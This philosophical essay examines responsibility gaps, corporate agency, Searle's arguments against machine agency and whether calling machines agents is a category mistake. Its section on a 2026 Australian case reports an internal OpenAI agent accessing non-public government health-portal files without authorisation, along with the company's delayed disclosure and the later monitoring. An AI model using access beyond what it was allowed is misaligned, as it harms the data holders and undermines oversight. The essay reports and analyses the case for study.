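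An agreement probably cannot transfer guilt. A father who offers to serve his son's prison sentence does not become guilty of the son's crime. A commander can, however, agree to take on a duty to explain what happened, compensate the victims and put things right. If she is also guilty, it is because she sent out a weapon she knew she could not control, and she would be guilty of that even if she had signed nothing.

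Responsibility may also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had very little control. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The user who asked for more disk space would be easy to blame because she gave the instruction. It would be fairer to have the developer answer for how the model handles ordinary instructions, and to have whoever built the harness answer for letting the model delete files without asking. The user would then answer only for ignoring a clear warning.

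Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and machines. They argue that an ethics sink results from how people design a system and the institution around it, so an institution that contains one has been negligent. They recommend clear lines of human accountability and say that staff who work with an AI system must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. If a caseworker refuses somebody a benefit on a model's recommendation, she should be able to check the recommendation, and her superiors should have to answer for the decision to use the model.

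Some harms would remain even then. Everyone involved may have taken every reasonable precaution, as sometimes happens when a well-tested medicine turns out to have a rare side effect. The victim may deserve compensation even if no one is to blame.

### Companies and states

Responsibility gaps existed before learning machines. In March 1987, the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because English law then required them to prove the guilt of an individual senior enough to count as the company's mind.

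Christian List and Philip Pettit use the case in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that we should sometimes hold a group responsible over and above its members. On their account, a group is fit to bear responsibility for a choice if it meets these conditions:

- It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence needed to judge its options by moral standards.
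- It has the control needed to choose between them.

A company can meet these conditions without having feelings of its own, because its members supply the judgement and its procedures combine their views. The combined view may even be one that most members reject. Suppose three directors have a policy of releasing a product only if its tests and its monitoring are both adequate.

| | Are the tests adequate? | Is the monitoring adequate? | Should we release it? |
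|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and applies its policy to the results, it will release the product, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Blaming each director for her own opinion would not account for the decision. The board as a whole made it, and only the board can change the procedure.

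One account in international relations theory holds that states and companies are moral agents because they can deliberate, review their own conduct and act on their decisions, and because they keep their identity as members come and go. A machine with comparable capacities would be a "synthetic moral agent". None exists yet, because a machine would first need "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise its programming for its own reasons. A naval gun system that finds, tracks and fires at targets without human help is autonomous only in a much weaker sense.

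If the requirement is that the machine be able to edit its own code, it is an odd one. People cannot edit their own brains, and a program that rewrote itself at random would be no closer to moral agency. Presumably the machine must be able to see something wrong with the policies it acts on and change them for that reason. Companies do this when they rewrite their procedures after an accident, but a language model with fixed parameters can do it only within the text that the software around it keeps.

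The comparison with companies supports the case for machine accountability in one respect. If a company can be accountable without feeling anything, a lack of feeling is not enough to rule machines out, and Himma and Véliz have to explain why machines differ. The obvious explanation is that a company contains people, whereas a language model does not. When a court convicts a company, its managers can feel ashamed, understand why the victims are angry and argue for a change of policy. The demand that Darwall finds in blame reaches the company through them.

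A court can take money from a company, but a language model owns nothing. Punishing a company or a state may also hurt innocent employees or citizens. A machine has no members to hurt, though shutting it down might hurt an elderly man who depended on it for his care. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else. For existing systems, transferring the liability is the realistic option.

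### How people divide the blame

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested whether ordinary people see the difference between machines and companies. They gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly risks causing serious harm. The story ended either with harm or without it. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whichever agent did it, and blamed the agents to a similar degree. But they were less willing to blame the robot when harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may realise, once there is a victim, that blaming the robot could let the responsible humans escape blame.

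In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha studied how people divide blame between a machine, its designers and its users. Across three studies, 1,153 participants read about harm that an AI system had caused. The more unfair or harmful they considered the system's behaviour, the more they blamed the designers and users, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed any of the three. The best predictor of how much people blamed the system was whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response at all.

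The participants seem to have held the humans answerable for how bad the outcome was, while their blame of the machine depended more on their general view of machines. They were reacting to written stories, and people who meet a real machine may react differently. In one army test, a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect lost a leg each time it set off a mine and kept dragging itself forward. When it had one leg left, the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

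### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case from Australia shows how people divided the work of explaining and apologising for a real harm. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

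The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs. Staff saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month.

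OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company said that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to, and that it should have handled its response better. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and began by apologising. The head of the company, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

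The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and members wanted to know why the government had heard so late. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell. He accepted that neither reason was good enough.

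Kwon answered for the delay in the full sense, because people at OpenAI had chosen it for reasons he could state and the committee could reject. He could not do this for the breach itself, which he described as accidental, because nobody at the company had decided that an agent should open those files. If the agent had reasons of its own, he could only report on them from outside, as a minister might report on an official she had never met.

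OpenAI could still be accountable for the breach. It had chosen to run an agent with fewer safeguards than its public models, and took almost two months to notice what the agent had done. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet improperly. It had since warned the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This suggests that better monitoring was possible, but doesn't show that OpenAI should have known in June that it needed it.

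A company can also accept a duty to put things right without saying how far it was to blame. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called itself "accountable for showing Australians that we're making meaningful changes". Kwon promised to tell affected organisations about breaches immediately, and said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Reporting such breaches was voluntary at the time, but both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

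The legal consequences for OpenAI have so far been slight. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

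On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator that could impose penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another recommendation, to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

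As described, the offence would require prosecutors to show that the company had failed to take reasonable steps, and a court would need to work out which steps are reasonable for a developer that cannot predict everything its model will do. Prosecutors would not have to show that the model intended anything, or find a guilty executive. The ferry prosecution failed because they could not find one.

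## Searle's argument that computers have no agency of their own

Australia's proposed offence leaves open whether a model can intend anything. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) thought that no computer can, and that computers don't want or decide anything either, however well they behave as if they did.

Searle developed the argument over more than three decades. In 1980 he argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In 1990 he added that computation exists only relative to the people who use or interpret a machine, and in 2014 he concluded that computers literally have no motivation, autonomy or agency.

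### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle's argument depends on how something comes to have intentionality, or "aboutness". In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he used thirst to explain the differences:

- Intrinsic intentionality: a thirsty woman wants water, and her desire is about water whatever anyone else thinks.
- Derived intentionality: the French sentence "J'ai soif" means "I am thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way.
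- As-if intentionality: a gardener says that his lawn is thirsty. The lawn behaves a little as if it wanted water, but it doesn't want anything.

A French sentence really means something, even though people gave it its meaning. Calling a lawn thirsty is only a figure of speech. Searle thought people speak figuratively about machines in this way because tools extend human purposes, so it seems natural to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature.

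When a credit-scoring model outputs 0.8, the number is about an applicant's risk in the derived sense, because the lender uses it that way. A language model involves both derived and as-if intentionality. If it writes "these appear to be duplicates" in its log, the words are about files because English speakers use them to talk about files. But Searle would say that the model only behaves as if it believes the files are duplicates.

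### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, the program could infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

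Searle imagines himself alone in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside send in two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and sending other symbols back. Although he doesn't know it, the first batch is background information about restaurants, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions. The symbols he sends out are answers to the questions, as good as a native speaker's.

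If he also received stories and questions in English, he would answer them equally well. But he would understand the English and not the Chinese, even though he has everything for the Chinese that a program could give a computer. So a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, or at least not because of the program.

Searle argues that programs have only syntax, which consists of the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, while understanding requires semantics, or meaning. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Searle* says that the same syntactical system can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. The rules in the Chinese room determine which symbol follows which, but not whether any symbol refers to a hamburger.

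### Whether a machine computes by itself

In 1980 Searle took for granted that a computer at least manipulates symbols. He withdrew this assumption ten years later in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990). He pointed out that a thermostat has to produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. These could be voltages, water in pipes or the pecks of trained pigeons, because no physical property makes a state a 0 or a 1.

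A small circuit illustrates the point. Suppose it has two inputs and puts out a high voltage only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high stands for 1 | If high stands for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If a high voltage stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But if it stands for 0, the same circuit computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. An engineer who examined only the voltages could not tell which function the circuit was computing.

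Searle calls computation "observer relative" and compares computers with chairs. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only relative to people who use it as one. He makes an exception for a person who does long division by consciously going through the steps, because she really is following rules, and this explains what she writes down. A commercial computer, in his view, only behaves as if it were following rules, and its users supply the interpretation.

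Observer-relative facts need not be matters of opinion. A banknote is worth ten pounds only because people treat it as money, but anyone who thinks it is worth twenty is wrong. New Savanna (2017) notes that Searle's later argument relies on this sort of distinction between what a thing's existence depends on and how we can know about it.

### From computation to agency

Searle's *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014) reviewed Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom's book warns that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy us. Searle replied that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that a malicious motive would have to be real for us to fear it, and that it could not be real without consciousness.

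*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes much of this passage, including Searle's remarks on Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle argued that to play chess, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that, for example, a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was not conscious of anything, so Searle denied that it had literally played chess.

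The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Beliefs, desires and intentions are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to make a system's states about anything.
4. So nothing has beliefs, desires or intentions just because it runs a program.
5. Symbols and computations exist only relative to people who assign or interpret them.
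6. So a computer, considered in itself, only goes through physical changes such as changes of voltage, and the meaning of its symbols comes from its makers and users.
7. Only a being capable of consciousness can have beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, and computers are not conscious.
8. Motivation, autonomy and agency require beliefs, desires and intentions of one's own.
9. So computers literally have no motivation, autonomy or agency.

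The argument needs the premise about consciousness because the Chinese room shows at most that a program isn't enough for a mind. A computer also has circuits, which might produce a mind for reasons unrelated to the program. Maxwell (1980), in *Intentionality: Hardware, not software*, quotes Searle as believing that "only beings capable of conscious states are capable of Intentional states", while admitting that he did not know how to demonstrate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* adds that the 1980 argument does not directly support his later emphasis on consciousness, since someone might think that a program could produce understanding without consciousness.

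### What Searle does not claim

Searle thought that machines can think, since people are machines of a certain kind. An artefact could think too, in his view, if it had causal powers equal to those of a brain, though its chemistry might be quite different. In a 1990 letter, he rejected the suggestion that he considered computers incapable of consciousness because they consist of transistors. Aeroplanes don't need feathers, he wrote, but like birds they must overcome gravity. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes a similar comparison from the review of Bostrom, that an artificial heart pumps blood but a computer model of a heart does not.

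This makes Searle's flat denial in 2014 look too strong. He called it an empirical question which materials can produce a mind. If he was right, it is also an empirical question whether a particular computer's circuits do. We may have no good reason to think they do, but that is a weaker claim than the one he made about all future computers.

People sometimes describe Searle as accusing his opponents of a category error, a term that goes back to Gilbert Ryle. His own terms in the 1990 address are "observer relative", "fallacy" and "incoherent". McGinn (2014), in a letter supporting the review, calls the mistake a confusion between intrinsic and projected information. The charge of incoherence comes closest to a charge of category error. Preston explains in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that Searle thought computational theories of mind had no clear enough sense even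 to be false. But Searle made that charge against the idea that brains are intrinsically computers. When he writes that computers literally have no agency, he seems to be denying a claim he fully understands.

### The systems and robot replies

Some critics accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but argue that he is only part of a system, which includes the rules and the paper, and that the system as a whole understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he didn't understand Chinese, the system wouldn't either.

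This doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a large man has a small heart. Searle's better answer is that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But a defender of the systems reply would deny that, so the example cannot settle the dispute by itself.

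There is also some reason to doubt the man's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. None of the neurons understands English, so they would find it implausible that together they produced somebody who does, but they would be wrong.

Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible. Searle replied that physicists can explain how waves produce light, whereas symbols have no physical powers. This is a good reply to the view that an abstract set of rules could produce a mind, but a weaker one to the view that a running program could, because a running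 program is a physical process. Searle would attribute all the effects of that process to the hardware, but then the hardware might be what produces the mind.

Other critics propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle points out that these critics have already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and sending out others that move the arms. He doesn't know where the symbols come from or what they do, so he still understands nothing. But defenders of machine minds can accept the concession, because their view requires only that the whole robot understands. The man's ignorance is as weak a reason to doubt this as it was to doubt that the whole room understands.

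### Whether everything is a computer

Searle claimed in his address that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of movement among the wall's molecules had the same structure as the program. The biologist John Maynard Smith objected to a similar claim in an exchange of letters that year. He wrote that we can describe digestion in computational terms and simulate it on a computer, but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate the weather.

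David Chalmers made this objection more precise in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). To run a program, a system must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it doesn't receive. A computer running Wordstar displays an "a" when someone types "a", and it would have displayed a "b" if they had typed "b". But there is no reason to think that the molecules in the wall would have moved in the matching way if the input had been different.

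Searle accepted that a better definition of computation would probably stop the wall from counting as a computer, but he thought this would make no difference, because someone must still assign the 0s and 1s. The circuit that computes either AND or OR supports him. Its causal structure is fixed, but it computes a particular function only once someone has decided what a high voltage stands for.

Preston agrees about the assignment but thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong name for it. Whether a machine is a computer depends on whether somebody once made the assignment, not on who is observing it or what anyone now thinks. Similarly, a piece of paper is currency because a central bank once gave it that status. He also objects that a property can be intrinsic without belonging to physics. For example, a heart is a pump whether or not anyone regards it as one.

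Searle's point about computation is also a problem for people who dismiss a machine as "only a computer". If being a computer depends on how people treat a thing, then calling it one does not settle what else it may be. The voltages in the machine are as real as the chemistry of a brain, and we would still have to find out what they can produce. Searle himself accepted that human beings can think and that they also run any number of programs, in the sense that they could be described that way.

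### Dennett on intrinsic intentionality

Daniel Dennett denied that anything, including people, has intrinsic intentionality. In *The Intentional Stance*, he imagines a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into a state that means "a quarter is here". Its owners then move it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the same state now means that a local coin is there, because a state's meaning depends on the job it does.

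Dennett thinks human minds are like this too. He imagines someone who wants to survive frozen for 400 years and builds a robot to protect her during that time. The robot has to make plans and deal with other robots, but its purposes derive from hers. According to some biologists, our bodies evolved as machines for preserving our genes. If so, Dennett argues, our purposes are derived as well, and a robot's purposes are not second-rate merely because they are derived.

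Searle thought that without a distinction between real and as-if intentionality, we would have to attribute minds to everything. In 1980 he criticised the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He argued that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats cannot explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats. Dennett can answer that the difference is one of degree, though a large one.

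Another difficulty for Dennett is that derived intentionality seems to need a source. French sentences get their meaning from French speakers, but evolution had no thoughts or purposes to pass on. Dennett accepts this and holds that having a function is enough. His view is plausible for the vending machine but harder to believe about thirst, because a woman's desire for water seems to be about water however thirst evolved.

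### Food, borders and timetables

In a letter responding to the review, Floridi objected to Searle's division of the world into what is observer-relative and what is not, arguing that many properties are relational. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but this doesn't make it a matter of interpretation, because sand is never food. Floridi thinks the information in a train timetable is relational in the same way, since it requires the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. He wrote that treating information as either relative or absolute is like insisting that a border between two nations must lie inside one of them.

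Searle's reply in the same exchange does not mention food. He repeats that information exists either in conscious minds or, derivatively, in things such as books and temperature gauges. He could have answered that food is observer-independent, because grass nourished animals long before anyone had a view about it. A relation between two things can hold without an observer. The timetable example supports Searle more than Floridi, since a timetable would be only ink on paper if there were no people who could read it.

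Floridi's point could still matter to moral agency. On Brandom's account, whether someone holds a commitment depends both on what she can do and on other people keeping track of her commitments, and that status does not fit easily under either of Searle's headings. But Floridi did not credit machines with minds, and he wrote in the same letter that digital systems cannot think or know and are no cleverer than a toaster.

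### Danger without real motives

Other critics dispute only Searle's conclusion that superintelligent computers would not be dangerous, not his view of computers. MIRI argues that Searle misunderstood Bostrom's worry. Bostrom was worried about a system that is very good at finding ways to reach some outcome and whose plans treat people as resources or obstacles, not about a machine that would come to hate people. He had written in *Superintelligence* that whether such a machine would have "true intentionality" was irrelevant to his concerns.

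MIRI illustrates this with a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush her. She would care which moves Deep Blue makes, not whether it meets a definition of "chess player". In a real case from 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes because of faulty software, although nobody intended the trades and the program had no malice.

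Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, likewise argues that the danger of AI depends on its behaviour, not on whether it is conscious. Google took great care over the safety of its self-driving cars, although nobody thought the cars intended to hit anyone. *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion started by Forumite (2022), includes a suggestion by Chalmers that we could define intelligence by what a system does. Machines with superintelligent outputs would then transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

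Searle allowed that a computer's behaviour is enough if we only want it to fly a plane or win at chess, and that a person could program robots to kill. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers, like other tools, are dangerous only when people misuse them. The Knight Capital case shows that this view is too narrow, because a program can do great harm that nobody wanted.

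But none of these replies shows that a computer has a motive. MIRI treats words such as "goal" and "belief" as shorthand that Bostrom could do without. Someone could therefore accept Searle's argument about agency and still fear a superintelligent computer, as people fear floods. If Searle is right about agency, the computer could not be guilty of the deaths it caused, but they would be no less likely.

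### Trained networks, images and tools

Searle's 1980 argument concerned programs with hand-written rules for particular kinds of story. Developers don't write such rules for a language model, because training sets its parameters. But a trained model still runs as a program, and Searle said his argument applied to any formal program. On his argument, the man in the Chinese room would multiply and add numbers instead of looking up symbols, and he would still understand nothing.

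A language model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Doing one a second nonstop, the man in Searle's Chinese room would need more than 600 years. Searle could reply that working faster would not teach the man any Chinese. That seems right about the man, but his slowness makes the example a poor guide to the whole system, since nobody has a clear idea of what the process would be like at full speed. The Churchlands make a similar point with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, creating electromagnetic waves but moving too slowly to produce visible light.

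A more important difference is that nobody assigned meanings to most of what goes on inside a trained network. Engineers decided which voltages count as 0s and 1s, but not which pattern of activity would stand for spiders. Gurnee and colleagues had to discover that pattern before they could swap it for another. Preston's account of assignment doesn't obviously cover this case.

Searle accepted in 1990 that we might discover patterns in nature, and he would probably say that the spider pattern is about spiders only to the researchers. Tree rings likewise vary with a tree's age but are about its age only to someone who counts them. However, the rings don't guide anything the tree does, while the spider pattern helps the model produce correct answers about spiders. The pattern is therefore more like a belief than tree rings are, though on Searle's view it would still lack intrinsic intentionality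 if the model isn't conscious.

Models that take in images give new support to the robot reply. A model trained on both photographs and text can connect the word "hamburger" with pictures of hamburgers as well as with other words. Searle would give the same answer as before, because the images reach the model as numbers. But light reaches the brain as nerve impulses, and no single neuron understands that the impulses are about hamburgers. Searle thinks the brain does something more with them, but he leaves it to biologists to find out what.

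Searle often remarked that simulation is not duplication, and that a simulated rainstorm does nothing to end a drought. But a model that uses tools can actually delete someone's photographs or book a flight. So even if Searle is right about everything else, the model can do things that we identify by their effects, though it could not betray someone or keep a promise out of loyalty, because those acts require a motive.

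The Hedgehog Review makes a related point about the artificial heart, which duplicates a real heart in pumping blood but cannot skip a beat in a moment of terror. A tool-using model may likewise duplicate some parts of human agency, such as carrying out a long task and correcting its mistakes, without wanting anything.

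## Whether "the machine is an agent" is a category mistake or merely false

Searle thought the claim that computers have agency was false. Others make the stronger charge that calling a machine an agent is a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue. "Grass is blue" is merely false, because grass could have been blue, but nothing would count as a number having a colour. If machine agency is like that, testing machines for it is pointless, because no machine could pass.

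### Ryle and the visitor to Oxford

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", imagines a visitor who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects another building, but the University is just what he has already seen, organised in a certain way.

Ryle thought that exposing category mistakes could make philosophical problems disappear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, he got the idea partly from Bertrand Russell, who had found a paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Russell argued that it is meaningless to say that a set is or isn't a member of itself, so the paradox can't be meaningfully stated.

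Ryle applied this to the mind. Descartes had held that the mind is a non-physical thing inside the body, and philosophers had wondered ever since how such a thing could move an arm. Ryle thought they were making the visitor's mistake. They had seen everything a person does and can do, and then looked for her mind as one more thing behind it.

Ryle's own view may favour machines. He thought that when we call a clown's pretended stumble clever, we are describing how the clown stumbles, not a hidden event that comes before it. A critic who grants that a machine does everything an agent does, but objects that there is no agent behind the behaviour, comes close to making the same mistake as Ryle's visitor, who has seen the colleges and libraries and asks where the University is.

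Working well isn't enough to make something an agent. Ryle pointed out that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, because being intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". The same goes for a thermostat. A tool-using language model is a harder case, since Ryle also counted being ready to notice and correct one's lapses as a sign of intelligence, and these models often correct themselves mid-task. He would probably have wanted to know how they behave in many other situations, so his view gives little support to dismissing machine agency without looking at behaviour.

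### What is wrong with "the number two is blue"

Defining a category mistake is harder than it looks. Ofra Magidor, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, considers the definition that it assigns to a thing a property that only things of another category can truly have. By that definition, "two is odd" would be a category mistake, because only odd numbers are odd, but it is just false. Philosophers therefore usually start from clear examples and ask what is wrong with them. They have given several answers:

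- The sentence is ungrammatical. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that a verb such as "admire" needs an animate subject, so "sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. But Hebrew has a special verb for picking grapes, which sounds just as wrong when someone uses it of dates, and it is hard to believe that grammar contains a rule about grapes.
- The sentence is grammatical but meaningless. This has been the most popular answer. Its main difficulty is that "the thing I am thinking about is green" is absurd if the speaker is thinking about the number two and fine if she is thinking about a pen, although the words mean the same both times.
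- The sentence has a meaning but is neither true nor false. This conflicts with the principle that a statement is true if things are as it describes them and false if they are not.
- The sentence is so obviously false that nobody could have a reason to assert it. But "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false too, and it doesn't sound odd in the same way.
- The sentence takes something false for granted. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and "the number two is green" presupposes that the number two has a colour. This explains why "the number two isn't green" is equally odd, while "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green" is not. It doesn't explain why category mistakes seem so different from a mistake about George.

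These answers affect the charge against machines because they differ on whether a category mistake can also be false. If category mistakes are meaningless, "the machine is an agent" cannot be both a category mistake and false. If they are obvious falsehoods, it can, and some philosophers who favour the answer about presuppositions also count such sentences as false. It is therefore more useful to ask whether anything could make the sentence true. Nothing could give the number two a colour, but the dispute about machines is over whether anything could give them intentions.

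### Four sentences about blame, decisions and lies

Two features of category mistakes give us a rough test. The oddity normally survives negation, and it can come and go with the context.

| Sentence | Is its negation odd? | When does it sound normal? |
|---|---|---|
| The number two is to blame | Yes | When "number two" is a suspect in a line-up |
| The thermostat decided to turn the heating on | Somewhat | When an engineer is explaining how the heating works |
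| The model lied | No | When a user finds that a language model has invented a source |
| The company lied | No | In almost any context |

Saying that the number two isn't to blame for the fire is as strange as saying that it is, because both suggest that numbers can start fires. A different context removes the strangeness only if it changes what the words refer to or mean. An accountant who finds that somebody typed a 2 instead of a 7 might say that the 2 is to blame for the wrong total, but she means only that it caused the error.

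The result for the thermostat is less clear. "The thermostat didn't decide to leave the heating off" is odd because it suggests that the thermostat might have decided this. The test works only with denials like this one, which assume that the word could apply. "The thermostat didn't decide anything, it's just a switch" sounds fine, but a person who says it is rejecting the word "decide" for thermostats altogether, just as we can reject "blue" for the number two by saying that numbers have no colour.

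"The model didn't lie, its information was out of date" makes sense as an ordinary denial, and someone could investigate whether it is correct. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* claims that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con", because a liar has to know the truth and depart from it on purpose. This is a reason to call "the model lied" false rather than senseless, because it names conditions that a liar meets and a model supposedly doesn't. Researchers could look for evidence about the first condition by checking whether the model's internal activity represented the right answer while it was writing the wrong one. Such evidence would not show that the model meant to deceive anyone.

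The sentence about the company sounds the most natural, but it may be shorthand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a waiter who says, "The ham sandwich left without paying", meaning the customer who ordered it. "The company lied" may likewise mean that its managers lied. It could be true even if no individual lied, but only if groups are agents in their own right. "The model lied" is not normally shorthand for a claim about people, because a user who says it doesn't usually mean that the developers lied.

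So only the sentence about the number behaves like a clear category mistake. This counts against the charge, but only weakly, because the test mostly shows what speakers take for granted. Magidor notes that "the priest is pregnant" can sound like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but ordinary to people who know of churches that ordain women. Someone who finds "the model lied" absurd may be relying on a similar assumption about machines. Nor is the sentence true just because many people now find it natural, since they may be using a figure of speech, as when people call a lawn thirsty.

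Magidor also argues that the presuppositions behind such sentences are narrower than they seem. Once a mathematician has explained that some polynomials are prime, just as some numbers are, she can call a particular polynomial prime without sounding absurd. So "prime" doesn't presuppose that its subject is a number. Similarly, "lied" may presuppose only that its subject makes claims, not that it is human. If language models don't make claims, as Fenoglio's argument implies, then "the model lied" and "the model didn't lie" both presuppose something false. But so does a discussion of when George stopped smoking, if he never smoked. In both cases we would be wrong about George or the model without confusing categories.

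The charge of a category mistake may also fit some words better than others. Ryle cited the joke that someone came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair, which is funny because "in" is used in two senses at once. "The trader and the trading program both bought shares at nine" doesn't sound like a joke, so "bought" seems to apply to both in much the same sense. "By ten they both regretted it" sounds like either a joke or a claim that needs a good deal of evidence.

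### Five errors that share a name

Critics of machine agency have several errors in mind. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker describe one in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). Neuroscientists often write that the brain believes, interprets or decides. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part", because it applies to part of a person words that make sense only when applied to the whole person. An aeroplane flies, for example, but its engine doesn't. They rely on Wittgenstein's remark that we can say something sees, hears or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one.

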